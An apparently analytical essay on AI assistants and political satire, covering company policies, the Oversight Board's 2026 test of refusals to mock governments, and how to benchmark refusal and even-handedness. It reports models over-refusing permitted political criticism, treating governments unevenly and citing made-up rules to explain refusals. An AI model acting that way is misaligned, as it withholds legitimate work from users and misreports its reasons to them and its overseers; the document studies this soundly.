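OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to treat political sides consistently. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. But it should also be able to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold, so this kind of neutrality is no reason to decline one-sided satire.

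OpenAI illustrates fairness with two students, Mike and Maria, who submit identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem. The assistant has to give both the same mark. By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes satire about Norway hiding its inflatable fjords should be just as willing to write about China hiding an inflatable mountain.

An assistant can be equally willing to mock different governments without making equally harsh jokes, because some governments have more to be ridiculed for. Neither company explains how to judge whether two satires of very different governments are equally fair. Written rules also don't guarantee fair behaviour, so the Oversight Board tested how models behave in 2026 by asking ten of them to mock governments.

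### Editing a story the user supplies

Some users want help with a story that already exists. OpenAI lets its assistant translate, summarise or correct text that the user has pasted in, even if the assistant would normally decline to write it, but the assistant can't add new forbidden content. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so changing its language or format adds little risk, and that many other tools could do the same job.

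This reasoning is convincing for translation but not for every edit to a satire. Suppose a user pastes in the finished Bergen story and asks the assistant to remove everything that sounds like a joke. The assistant might add no new claims, but it would be turning satire into false news. Sites like those that copied Christopher Blair's stories could use an assistant to do this in seconds.

An assistant should therefore judge an edit by the text it would produce. Declining to replace the disloyal fish with an explanation a real ministry might give is more likely to make a difference than declining to delete a satire notice, which achieves little.

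The Spec also limits what an assistant can do to make a story safer. If a user asks for a translation, the assistant shouldn't change anything else, although in a chat it can point out a problem. For example, it shouldn't add a satire label to the Norwegian version of a user's story without being asked, but it can suggest one.

### What the companies leave to other safeguards

OpenAI calls the Spec's section on limits a "currently comprehensive" list of situations in which the assistant should hold back. The list covers weapons, privacy, copyright and extremism, among other topics, but it has no general rule against writing misinformation or defaming people. The instruction to comply with applicable laws may cover some defamatory stories, but the original tap-water report is probably lawful.

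This gap is at least partly deliberate. The assistant will tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could pretend to be a shopkeeper. OpenAI calls this human misuse rather than a fault in the model, and can act against the user's account under its usage policies. It says spam and scams are similarly hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. Using the assistant's output to mislead others may also break the usage policies.

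OpenAI adds that the Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes monitoring and enforcement. Anthropic likewise tells Claude that it isn't the only safeguard against misuse. An assistant that acted as if it were the only safeguard would probably refuse far too many requests.

These other safeguards should work best against a user who asks for a hundred versions of the Bergen story, because the company can see the pattern across the account even if each request looks harmless alone. They do much less to stop a stranger who finds one published satire and pastes two paragraphs into a neighbourhood group. The stranger may not have an account to suspend, and suspending the satirist would punish the wrong person.

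The assistant can guard against that kind of copying only while it is writing. Neither the October 2025 Spec nor Anthropic's constitution tells it to build the joke into the plot or the first sentence.

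## Ten models asked to mock governments: the Oversight Board's 2026 test

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports a test of how evenly AI models treat different governments. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models for poems and protest flyers criticising governments and leaders around the world. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a flyer against Donald Trump every time but never one against Xi Jinping.

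Meta set up the Board to rule on disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and funds it through a trust that Meta doesn't control. The ten models included one of Meta's, but the company had no part in the research.

### Laws against insulting rulers

The Board wanted to know whether models are more reluctant to criticise a government that punishes its critics. Lèse-majesté laws make it a crime to insult or criticise royalty, and *desacato* laws do the same for insults to public officials. Unlike defamation law, these laws can punish mockery itself, so someone prosecuted for insulting a king would gain little by arguing, as *Hustler* could, that nobody would believe the joke.

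Many countries have laws against criticising authority but don't enforce them, so the Oversight Board looked at enforcement as well. It called a jurisdiction restrictive if it had such laws and actively enforced them, and permissive if it had no such laws or hardly ever used them. The Board partly relied on ratings by Freedom House, which scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. Freedom House rated all the restrictive jurisdictions "not free" and all the permissive ones "free".

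The restrictive group was Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the permissive group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both groups include monarchies, so a general reluctance to mock royalty can't easily explain a difference between them.

### What the Board asked for

In each jurisdiction, the Board chose four targets: a named leader, a high office such as "the King", a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It made seven requests about each target. Two were for criticism, as a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether the target had done a good job. The other two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

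A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers made every request five times. Of the resulting 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 usable replies. The wording stayed the same apart from the names, so a model that wrote a limerick about one president but refused to write one about another was responding to the target's identity or location.

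The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, through cloud services run by Google and Microsoft. They switched off those services' extra safety filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Without that instruction, the models might have refused more often.

### Refusals by country and model

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. For China, the figure was 45%, according to Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026).

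The Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for others, after allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. Ten jurisdictions are too few for a precise estimate. Anything from 2.75 to 27 times would fit the data, though even 2.75 times is a substantial difference.

The averages hide enormous differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks from eight of the ten:

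| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |

Claude Opus 4 refused about 55% of requests even for permissive jurisdictions. Without it, the average for that group would have been about 9%. (The names are the Board's shorthand. The exact versions were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

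An assistant can treat all governments alike and still refuse far too many requests. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly even-handed, but it declined nearly a quarter of requests for ordinary political criticism. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast were just as even-handed and declined none.

The models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups. Gemini 3 Flash was among the least likely to give an opinion, but it never refused to write a limerick or a flyer. That combination is sensible, because writing a limerick for a user isn't telling anyone what to think of the target.

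### Taiwan

Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Opus 4, the rates were 82.5% and 47.5%.

Some rows in the Oversight Board's table of these rates seem to have the wrong labels. In the table, Gemini 3 Flash refused a quarter of the requests about Taiwan, but according to the report's text it refused none. The Claude figures match the text, and mixed-up labels wouldn't change the average across all ten models, which is about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four.

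Some models probably treated Taiwan differently from Japan because they avoid subjects that seem politically sensitive, and Taiwan is sensitive because of its dispute with China. If they were simply applying each country's laws, they should have treated the two alike. They also don't seem to have been protecting authoritarian governments, since Taiwan's president is one of Beijing's main opponents. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that 15 of 17 models took measurably different positions depending on whether the question was in Chinese or English, which is another sign that models treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject.

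### Flyers, limericks and risk

Most models refused flyers more often than limericks. Several refusals mentioned that flyers can be used to bring people onto the streets. Claude Opus 4, for instance, declined to criticise the Chinese government in materials "for use in protests". A satirical conspiracy story is more like a limerick than a flyer, so the overall refusal rate of 34% probably overstates how often these models would refuse one on these grounds.

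There is a reasonable argument for caution about the flyers. The prompt began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a flyer against the King of Thailand seemed to be for use in Thailand, where it could get somebody arrested. The Board emphasises that the requests came from Australia, where such a flyer is legal, but no prompt mentioned Australia, and the models probably had no information about their origin. The Board may be right to worry that models might not help demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest about China, but it didn't test a request that mentioned Brisbane.

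The models' opinions also showed concern about safety. The models were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones. Of the 232 replies that said this about restrictive governments, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the equivalent replies about permissive governments.

Still, an assistant can mention a risk without refusing. A user in Bangkok may know more about the danger than the assistant, and may think the protest is worth the risk. A user in Brisbane would spend a few seconds reading a sentence about Thai law, but a refusal would leave them without a flyer.

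### A rule for some leaders

The refusals look least defensible when a model gives a general rule as its reason. Claude Sonnet 4 declined a flyer about President Erdoğan of Turkey and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It had no such difficulty with Trump or King Charles. The table shows how many of the five flyer requests about each named leader three of the models refused:

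| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
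| Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Five requests are too few for a difference between three refusals and four to mean much. But Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all ten flyers about Trump and Charles and none of the fifteen about the last three leaders, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Gemini 3 Pro also cited a rule when it refused a flyer about Xi, replying that it did not produce content that "attacks or critiques specific world leaders". But it wrote every flyer requested about six other leaders. Its reply about the King of Thailand was that it couldn't generate content that "violates lèse-majesté laws".

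The Oversight Board warns against treating models' explanations for their refusals as reliable. An explanation is more text that the model has generated, and it can sound plausible without describing what produced the refusal. Claude's rule about "any political figure" can't be the real explanation, because a model that followed it would have refused the flyers about Trump too. The reference to Thai law might be closer to the truth, but the test can't confirm that Thai law caused the refusal.

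The Board also looked at the reasoning some models produce before they answer. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned penal restrictions and lèse-majesté for almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian kings. This reasoning is a better clue to why a model responded as it did than the final answer alone, but the Board doesn't consider it reliable either.

### Possible causes

The causes could be the text the models learned from, the later training that shapes their behaviour, or the companies' fear of legal trouble. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor writes that inadequate checks by the companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

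The difference between Google's two models fits that view. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. If Google had decided to shield foreign rulers from criticism, it would presumably have applied that decision to both models.

Fame might explain part of the pattern, because English-language training text contains far more jokes about Trump than about Cambodia's king. The Board tried to reduce this problem by asking about offices and institutions as well as named people, but it didn't compare those kinds of target. Fame can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Boric and none about Xi, who is much better known.

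There is some evidence that training text can affect a model's answers. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained an older Llama model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, the retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original. This shows one way a government's control of the press could influence a model, but not that it caused the refusals the Board found.

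### When a poem counted as a refusal

Some models answered the request for a satirical limerick with one that wasn't satirical. The Oversight Board counted such a poem as a refusal if it was neutral or flattering and mentioned no bad trait or action of the target. For example, if a model had answered the request about the King of Thailand with five cheerful lines on his love of flying, that would have been a soft refusal under the Board's rule.

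The Board's test doesn't measure how sharp the satire was. A poem might count as compliance even if it contained only one feeble joke about a leader's tie. A model could therefore write savage limericks about Trump and timid ones about Xi and still appear even-handed. The Board noticed that some responses were sharp while others hedged, but left this for further study.

The test produced more than 13,000 replies, too many to read comfortably, so the Board used software to classify them. People first labelled 1,090 replies, which the researchers used to build a separate classifier for each of the seven prompts. The researchers then checked the classifiers on 390 other replies. Two reviewers labelled each of these without seeing the classifier's label or each other's, and the whole group settled the few disagreements.

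The software matched the reviewers on 380 of the 390. It missed five refusals and wrongly counted five compliant replies as refusals, so its errors roughly cancelled out. The errors showed no significant pattern by model or jurisdiction, and they were too rare to produce a gap between 14% and 34%.

### Satire about violence

The models refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence, for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. Half of these requests asked for a satirical limerick, but most models refused those too. Grok 4 Fast complied most often, supplying violent satire 35% of the time. It was also the only model whose refusal rate differed meaningfully by type of jurisdiction, refusing 89% of violent requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 61% about permissive ones.

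It is hard to know how many of these refusals were mistakes, because the prompt asked for a limerick "depicting or endorsing" violence. That wording covers both a poem that endorses killing a president, which could encourage violence, and ordinary slapstick in which a minister gets a custard pie in the face. A model that wrote a harsh limerick without violence would also have counted as refusing, although that might have been the best reply.

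### How far the results apply to conspiracy stories

The Board asked for limericks, not stories about secret plots. Hardly anyone would mistake a limerick for a news report, so refusing to write one does almost nothing to protect the public from false news. A model that declined a limerick about Xi might well decline a story in which China hides an inflatable mountain but write the one about Norway's inflatable fjords. The study can't show how any of the models would handle a request for the report on Bergen's tap water.

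The test also used only seven prompts, all in English, and other languages might produce a different pattern. *Cross-National Audit*, part of the same research as the *Nature* study, compared answers in English and in the local language for 37 countries. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government.

Consumer apps may behave differently again, because companies give them their own instructions and filters. The SpeechMap project measures how readily models help with political speech. After it published results for Grok 4 Fast, xAI changed the model's instructions. Compliance then rose from 77.9% to 97.9% for the version the Board later tested, so a company can apparently remove many refusals without training a new model.

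### Replies and a later test

The companies have said little about the findings. Several did not immediately reply to emails from the Associated Press (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). Meta declined to comment to *Fortune*, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, Osmonbekov reports. The Board has no formal power over models from companies other than Meta, and none of those companies had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

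The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced a refusal, and to name the country and the restriction. This would be useful, but the company would have to supply the notice itself, because an explanation generated by the model might include another rule that doesn't exist.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with newer models than those the Board tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government. The four American models refused 22.9% of requests set in China, 0.3% of those set in invented places and none of those set in a democracy. The four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China and 24% of those set in a democracy.

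This suggests that newer American models still treat China differently, though it isn't a replication, since none of the requests was for satire and China was the only restrictive country. It also supports the Board's finding on flyers. Across all the settings, the American models refused 15% of requests to help organise people and 0.5% of requests to help express an opinion.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models, 23% of the answers avoided the task without refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels. In English, only 2% did. Anyone who tests satire in several languages therefore needs to check for these soft refusals in each one.

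## How to test refusal and compliance on these requests

The Oversight Board's test didn't include satirical conspiracy stories, so a separate test is needed for them. DisElect is a good starting point. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, published this set of prompts in 2024 to measure how readily models write election disinformation.

### DisElect

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test built from eight claims. Four were about voting, such as a change of polling date, and four were about British Members of Parliament, such as that an MP was under investigation for colluding with China. The researchers put the claims into templates with the names of 50 towns and 50 MPs to produce 2,200 prompts, which they called malicious. Each prompt asked for the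 opening of a news article, tweets complaining about the news, replies agreeing with those tweets, or profiles of the fake accounts that would post the tweets. The researchers also added 50 harmless questions about elections.

They gave the prompts to 13 models and had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort the replies into four classes. "Refuse" meant the model explicitly declined. "Soft-refuse" meant it didn't decline but missed the intent of the request, for instance by staying neutral when the prompt asked for a complaint. Unreadable or confused replies were "incoherent", and the rest were "comply".

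Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any part of the test. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the harmless questions. All three were more likely to refuse when the prompt specified a right-wing voice, and when the MP was a woman or belonged to Labour. These models are long out of date, so the method is now more useful than the results.

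A test of satire should avoid some weaknesses of this method. Two hundred of the "malicious" prompts asked only for a profile of, for example, a left-wing resident of some town, and contained no false claim. Williams and colleagues say that models shouldn't necessarily refuse everything in the set, so a high refusal rate isn't a good score. The 2,200 prompts were also built from only eight claims, which limits what we can learn about how models treat new ones.

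The automatic judge was also less accurate on the harder distinctions. On 100 replies that the researchers labelled by hand, it was 96% accurate on refusals and 86% accurate on the other classes. About one in six of the replies it classified as refusals were not refusals.

### What to count as compliance

The finer six-label scheme in Jalal-Kamali separates full compliance from compliance with disavowal. When pressed for an objectionable slant, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the text 77 times out of 100 and Llama 3.3 did so 76 times, so a yes-or-no score would rate them nearly equal. But 30 of Llama's texts included a disavowal, compared with only 11 of Gemini's.

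Because the scheme counts satire itself as a disavowal, coders should record what the model wrote separately from whether it added a notice.

They should also ignore any stated refusal or agreement and judge what the reply delivers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) codes replies this way, as full, partial or non-compliance, because models sometimes refuse and then do the task, or agree and then don't. Its automatic judge, GPT-5.5, matched human labels for these three categories on 95 of 100 replies. It was only 83% accurate at recognising when a non-compliant reply offered a real alternative, which is one of the better ways to handle the tap-water request.

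Models often comply only partly with requests for fiction. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) asked four models for short stories in which a given statement was true, including ten conspiracy claims. The models wrote most of the stories, but ChatGPT often mentioned the claim without developing it. Mistral-7B-OpenOrca mostly wrote stories in which the claim was false and one character believed it. A satire written that way, in which the fjords are ordinary and only one man in Ålesund thinks otherwise, makes fun of him instead of the government.

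Comparing replies from several models can reveal such omissions. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures and looked for praise or accusations that at least 80% of the models mentioned but one left out. Similarly, if most models name the Norwegian government and one writes about "a small northern country", that reply is probably a soft refusal. The method fails when most models avoid the same thing, because the omission then looks normal.

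Noels and colleagues also separate refusals that a model writes from error messages and stock replies, which probably come from a filter outside the model. A company would fix the two kinds in different ways, so testers should count them separately.

Garbled replies also need their own code. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether they could answer questions about various politically sensitive topics. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 3% of the time, but 87% of its replies were irrelevant or nonsensical. Excluding those replies raised its refusal rate to 27%. The researchers concluded that the model was applying censorship, but it may have just failed to understand the question.

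### Harmless requests and even-handedness

Over-refusal benchmarks are collections of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The older ones are no longer much use for comparing leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several of them on six current models and found that the models now refuse very few of the prompts in the classic sets.

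But models still over-refuse on particular subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts about 92% of the time. A general benchmark could easily miss a similar problem with satire. There is some reason to expect one, because *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-5 sometimes declined to repeat a passage because it contained claims about real people that it couldn't verify, though it repeated many similar passages without objecting. Satire of real people is full of unverifiable claims, because the writer made them up.

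A test also needs harmful requests, or a model that wrote everything would get a perfect score. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process audio, reports refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately before combining them. Both refusal rates can rise together. Anthropic found that when its coding tool received cybersecurity requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

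Anthropic tests its models on elections with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Scores this close to perfect are reassuring about clear cases, but they can't show how the models handle hard ones like the tap-water report.

A separate question is whether a model treats opposing sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, where each pair approached one topic from opposing political perspectives. Some prompts asked for stories or jokes. An automatic grader judged whether the model had helped equally with both prompts in a pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude's newer models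 scored 95% and 96% in 2026, according to Tokenfeed.

The test mainly covers American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, as graders, agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But models can agree on a wrong verdict. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful but hadn't done what the user asked. A grader like that could miss a model that wrote a sharp satire of one party and a polite essay about the other.

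### Matched pairs for satirical conspiracy stories

A matched pair is two prompts that are identical except for one feature. Most of the pairs need a plot that suits any country, so it can't depend on local features such as fjords. For example, a ministry could secretly keep every public clock in the capital four minutes slow so that its minister is never late. This story works equally well in Oslo and Beijing, and it criticises something real.

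| Feature | One prompt | Its pair | Should the replies differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party | A Labour minister | A Conservative minister | No |
| Country | Norway's government | China's government | No |
| Target | The prime minister | A named school caretaker | Perhaps, with more care for the caretaker |
| Plausibility | The tap water contains tiny accountants | The tap water contains lead | Yes |
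| News format | A comic monologue | A news agency report | Only if the plot is believable |
| Election | Voting is three years away | Voting is on Monday | Only if the plot is believable and could affect votes |
| Signs of satire | "Shorten my story" | "Shorten my story and cut anything that sounds like a joke" | Yes, if the plot is believable |

A model that gave identical answers to every pair would therefore do badly. It should ignore the party and notice the lead.

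Some features matter only in combination. A deadpan agency report about tiny accountants is harmless, and a comic monologue about lead contamination usually is too, but an agency report about lead contamination could frighten a city. Testing plausibility and format separately could miss this, so the test should include plausible and absurd claims in both formats.

The test also needs many plots. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) put questions about nine conspiracy theories to seven chatbots in late 2024. The chatbots pushed back much more on some theories than on others, and their safeguards seemed to concentrate on racism and on national traumas such as 9/11. A test with a single plot about poisoned water might only measure how readily models refuse requests that mention poison.

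The wording around a request can matter as much as its subject. In *RefusalBench*, one change of framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from under 1% to 87%. Testers should therefore try each pair in several wordings, using the same wording for both prompts each time. They should also start a new conversation for each prompt. When Jordan had nine models answer a harmless factual question first, all nine became less willing to give a critical opinion about real institutions, by about 18 percentage points on average.

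Before researchers run the test, several people should independently decide which requests a model ought to fulfil. They will disagree about some, quite possibly including the original tap-water report. The researchers can publish the replies to those requests, but shouldn't count either compliance or refusal as a mistake.

### Four separate scores

The first score measures compliance, based on what the model delivered. The second measures whether the result is satire. Human raters can read the story without knowing which model wrote it, then name its target, say what it criticises and underline the jokes. If they can't name a target, the model has probably written something merely silly or removed the criticism without saying so.

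An automatic judge could do this more cheaply, but it is likely to misread irony. For example, a story might solemnly congratulate the minister on eleven years of perfect punctuality while every clock in Oslo runs slow. Read literally, this is praise, so a judge following the Oversight Board's rule for limericks, under which flattery counted as a refusal, could easily mark the story as a refusal. A program that searches for typical refusal phrases will make the same mistake if the ministry's spokesman answers every question with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". A judge might also make the opposite error and accept the lead story as satire because the spokesman has a funny name.

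High overall accuracy can hide this problem. If a tenth of the stories are deadpan, a judge that gets half of those wrong and everything else right will still be 95% accurate. Researchers should compare the judge's labels with people's labels on a sample with plenty of deadpan stories, and report its accuracy on those separately. Making the judge quote the joke before choosing a label may help, as Jalal-Kamali had judges quote the passage that supported each label.

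The judge should also not know what the researchers hope to find. Jalal-Kamali gave judges a note on what each prompt was meant to test. The judges repeated their original labels 96% of the time when they had the same note again, but only 87% when they didn't.

The third score measures even treatment. For pairs of requests that differ only in party or country, researchers can compare how often the model complies with each request. They can also replace the names in the two stories with blanks and ask raters which is harsher.

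The fourth is the excerpt test, which measures whether people believe a story copied without its context. Some readers see only the first two sentences, without a title, site or notice, while others see the whole story. Both groups say whether they think the events happened. The researchers should fix the rule for choosing excerpts in advance, since picking them by hand can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. Excerpts that could alarm people should name an invented town, and the researchers should tell all the readers afterwards what was made up.

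In DisElect, Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 readers whether a person or an AI had written each text. The answers don't show whether readers believed the texts, because a reader can be sure that a person wrote the story about the clocks and still not believe it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers test two models on 400 requests, and everyone agrees on how each request should be handled. Of these, 300 are harmless, and the other 100 ask the model to make a believable satire pass as news. A request counts as refused if the model doesn't deliver the text, whether or not it says so.

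| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 of 300 (20%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 80 of 100 (80%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |
| All requests refused | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Both models have the same overall refusal rate, but Model A refuses harmless and harmful requests equally often, while Model B mostly refuses harmful ones. The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. With 100 harmless requests and 300 harmful ones, Model B would refuse 56% of the total without behaving any differently.

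*AOR-Bench* combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses (T) and the share of harmless requests it fulfils (H) into one score, 2TH / (T + H). This score is more informative, giving Model A 0.32 and Model B 0.84. But a third model that refused 98% of harmful requests and 26% of harmless ones would also get 0.84, even though it would refuse thirteen times as many harmless requests as Model B, so the separate rates are still worth reporting.

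Now suppose the 300 harmless requests are 150 matched pairs, one about Norway's government and one about China's. Model A's 60 refusals fall like this:

| Model A's replies | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Refused both | 12 |
| Refused only the story about China | 33 |
| Refused only the story about Norway | 3 |
| Wrote both | 102 |

The model refused 45 stories about China (30%) and 15 about Norway (10%). In 33 of the 150 pairs it refused only the China story, and in 3 it refused only the Norway story. The gap is therefore (33 − 3) / 150, or 20 percentage points. Its approximate standard error is √(33 + 3 − (33 − 3)² / 150) / 150, or about 3.7 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 27 points. The true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger than 20 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

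Model B refused five stories about China and one about Norway, all in different pairs. Its gap is 2.7 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 5.8. This test is too small to tell whether the model treats the two governments alike or slightly favours China's. The interval formula is also unreliable when so few pairs differ.

These intervals assume 150 separate plots. If the researchers had reworded fifteen plots ten times each, the real uncertainty would probably be larger, and they should calculate it by resampling whole plots. Adding new plots helps more than rerunning the same prompts, because Jordan found that precision depended more on the number of different items than on the number of repeats. Very small tests can miss even large gaps. Under the strict standard that Jalal-Kamali used to allow for many comparisons, a test with 20 items would have a 1.7% chance of detecting a difference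 between 30% and zero, while a test with 50 items would have a 92% chance.

A judge that misses irony could distort these results. Suppose it labels 5% of Model B's 294 harmless stories as refusals because their jokes are subtle. That adds about 15 to the six real refusals, so the published rate of false refusals becomes 7% instead of 2%.

Finally, the researchers test Model B's harmless stories on 1,000 readers. Of the 500 who see only an excerpt, 110 (22%) think the events happened, compared with 30 of the 500 (6%) who see the whole story. Some people in either group will tick "true" carelessly, so the 16-point difference is more informative than the 22%. Its 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 20 points, without adjusting for several readers having judged each story.

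Model B's other scores would not have revealed this. It was right to write those stories, but some of them evidently depend on a joke that comes too late. If most of the 110 had read openings with no joke, Model B's maker could train it to put one in the first sentence and rerun the excerpt test.

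## Five requests worked through

Researchers who test assistants can set aside the requests that people disagree about, but an assistant has to answer them. These five run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- a comic story in which Norway's cabinet secretly inflates the fjords
- a news agency report in which a named minister hides postal votes
- the same report about an official whom hardly anyone has heard of
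- a comic plot with an ethnic or religious group behind it
- a finished satire that the user wants back without its jokes or its satire notice

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, argues that assistants should refuse very little. It applies the standard in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that lets governments restrict speech only through a clear rule, for a recognised purpose such as protecting public health or other people's reputations, and no more than necessary. Falsity alone does not justify a restriction, and the UN counts satire and parody as protected speech. The think tank admits that the treaty doesn't bind companies and that nobody has settled how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot. Still, anyone defending a refusal should be able to say what harm it prevents and why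 a milder response would not prevent it.

Disinformation researchers worry more about what happens to a text once other people have it. *Fake News or Truth?* (Rubin, Conroy and colleagues, 2016) describes satire as a deception that the author wants at least some readers to see through, and cites polling in which only 60% of Americans read past the headline. *Fake News vs Satire* (Golbeck, Mauriello and colleagues, 2018) found that many fake news sites call themselves satire at the bottom of the page, as an "out", though nothing in their articles is satirical. An assistant therefore can't conclude much from the word "satire" in a request.

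### The cabinet and the inflatable fjords

The fjord story makes fun of powerful people, nobody could do anything harmful with it, and it has no plot without the pumps. The permissive answer is to write it. A broader reason for doing so is the Oversight Board's warning, quoted by Tang, that careless AI companies could end up extending illegitimate limits on speech around the world.

A cautious reader might still worry about details such as the motive. Suppose the assistant has a cruise company pay the transport minister two million kroner to keep the fjords full. The fjord plot is still impossible, but the bribe isn't, and somebody could quote that sentence alone about a real minister. Having the company pay in buffet vouchers mostly removes the problem and makes the story funnier.

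The assistant should clearly grant this request. It should write the whole story, put a one-line notice above the title, and check the subplots for anything believable.

### Signs that separate satire from fake news

A report about a minister and some missing votes is harder to judge, and reliable signs of satire in the wording would help. Rubin and colleagues looked for such signs in 180 satirical and 180 legitimate news articles from the United States and Canada. The satirical articles often ended with a punchline, and their quotations had more clauses. The researchers' best program used grammar, punctuation, and whether the last sentence introduced a new person or place. About 90% of the articles it flagged as satire were satirical, and it identified 84% of the satirical articles.

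That program only distinguished satire from real news. Golbeck and colleagues compared 203 satirical and 283 fake news stories about American politics. A simple program classified 79.1% of them correctly based only on which words appeared in each story, while labeling every story fake would have been correct 58% of the time. Paranormal themes were more common in the satire, and conspiracy theories were more common in the fake news. About 27% of the fake stories combined a conspiracy theory with an extreme attack on a person or group, compared with 9% of the satirical ones.

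A story about a minister who rigs an election has that combination, so its plot is more typical of fake news than of satire. But Golbeck and colleagues excluded every borderline article, so their program is least useful for borderline stories, which are the ones an assistant would need help with.

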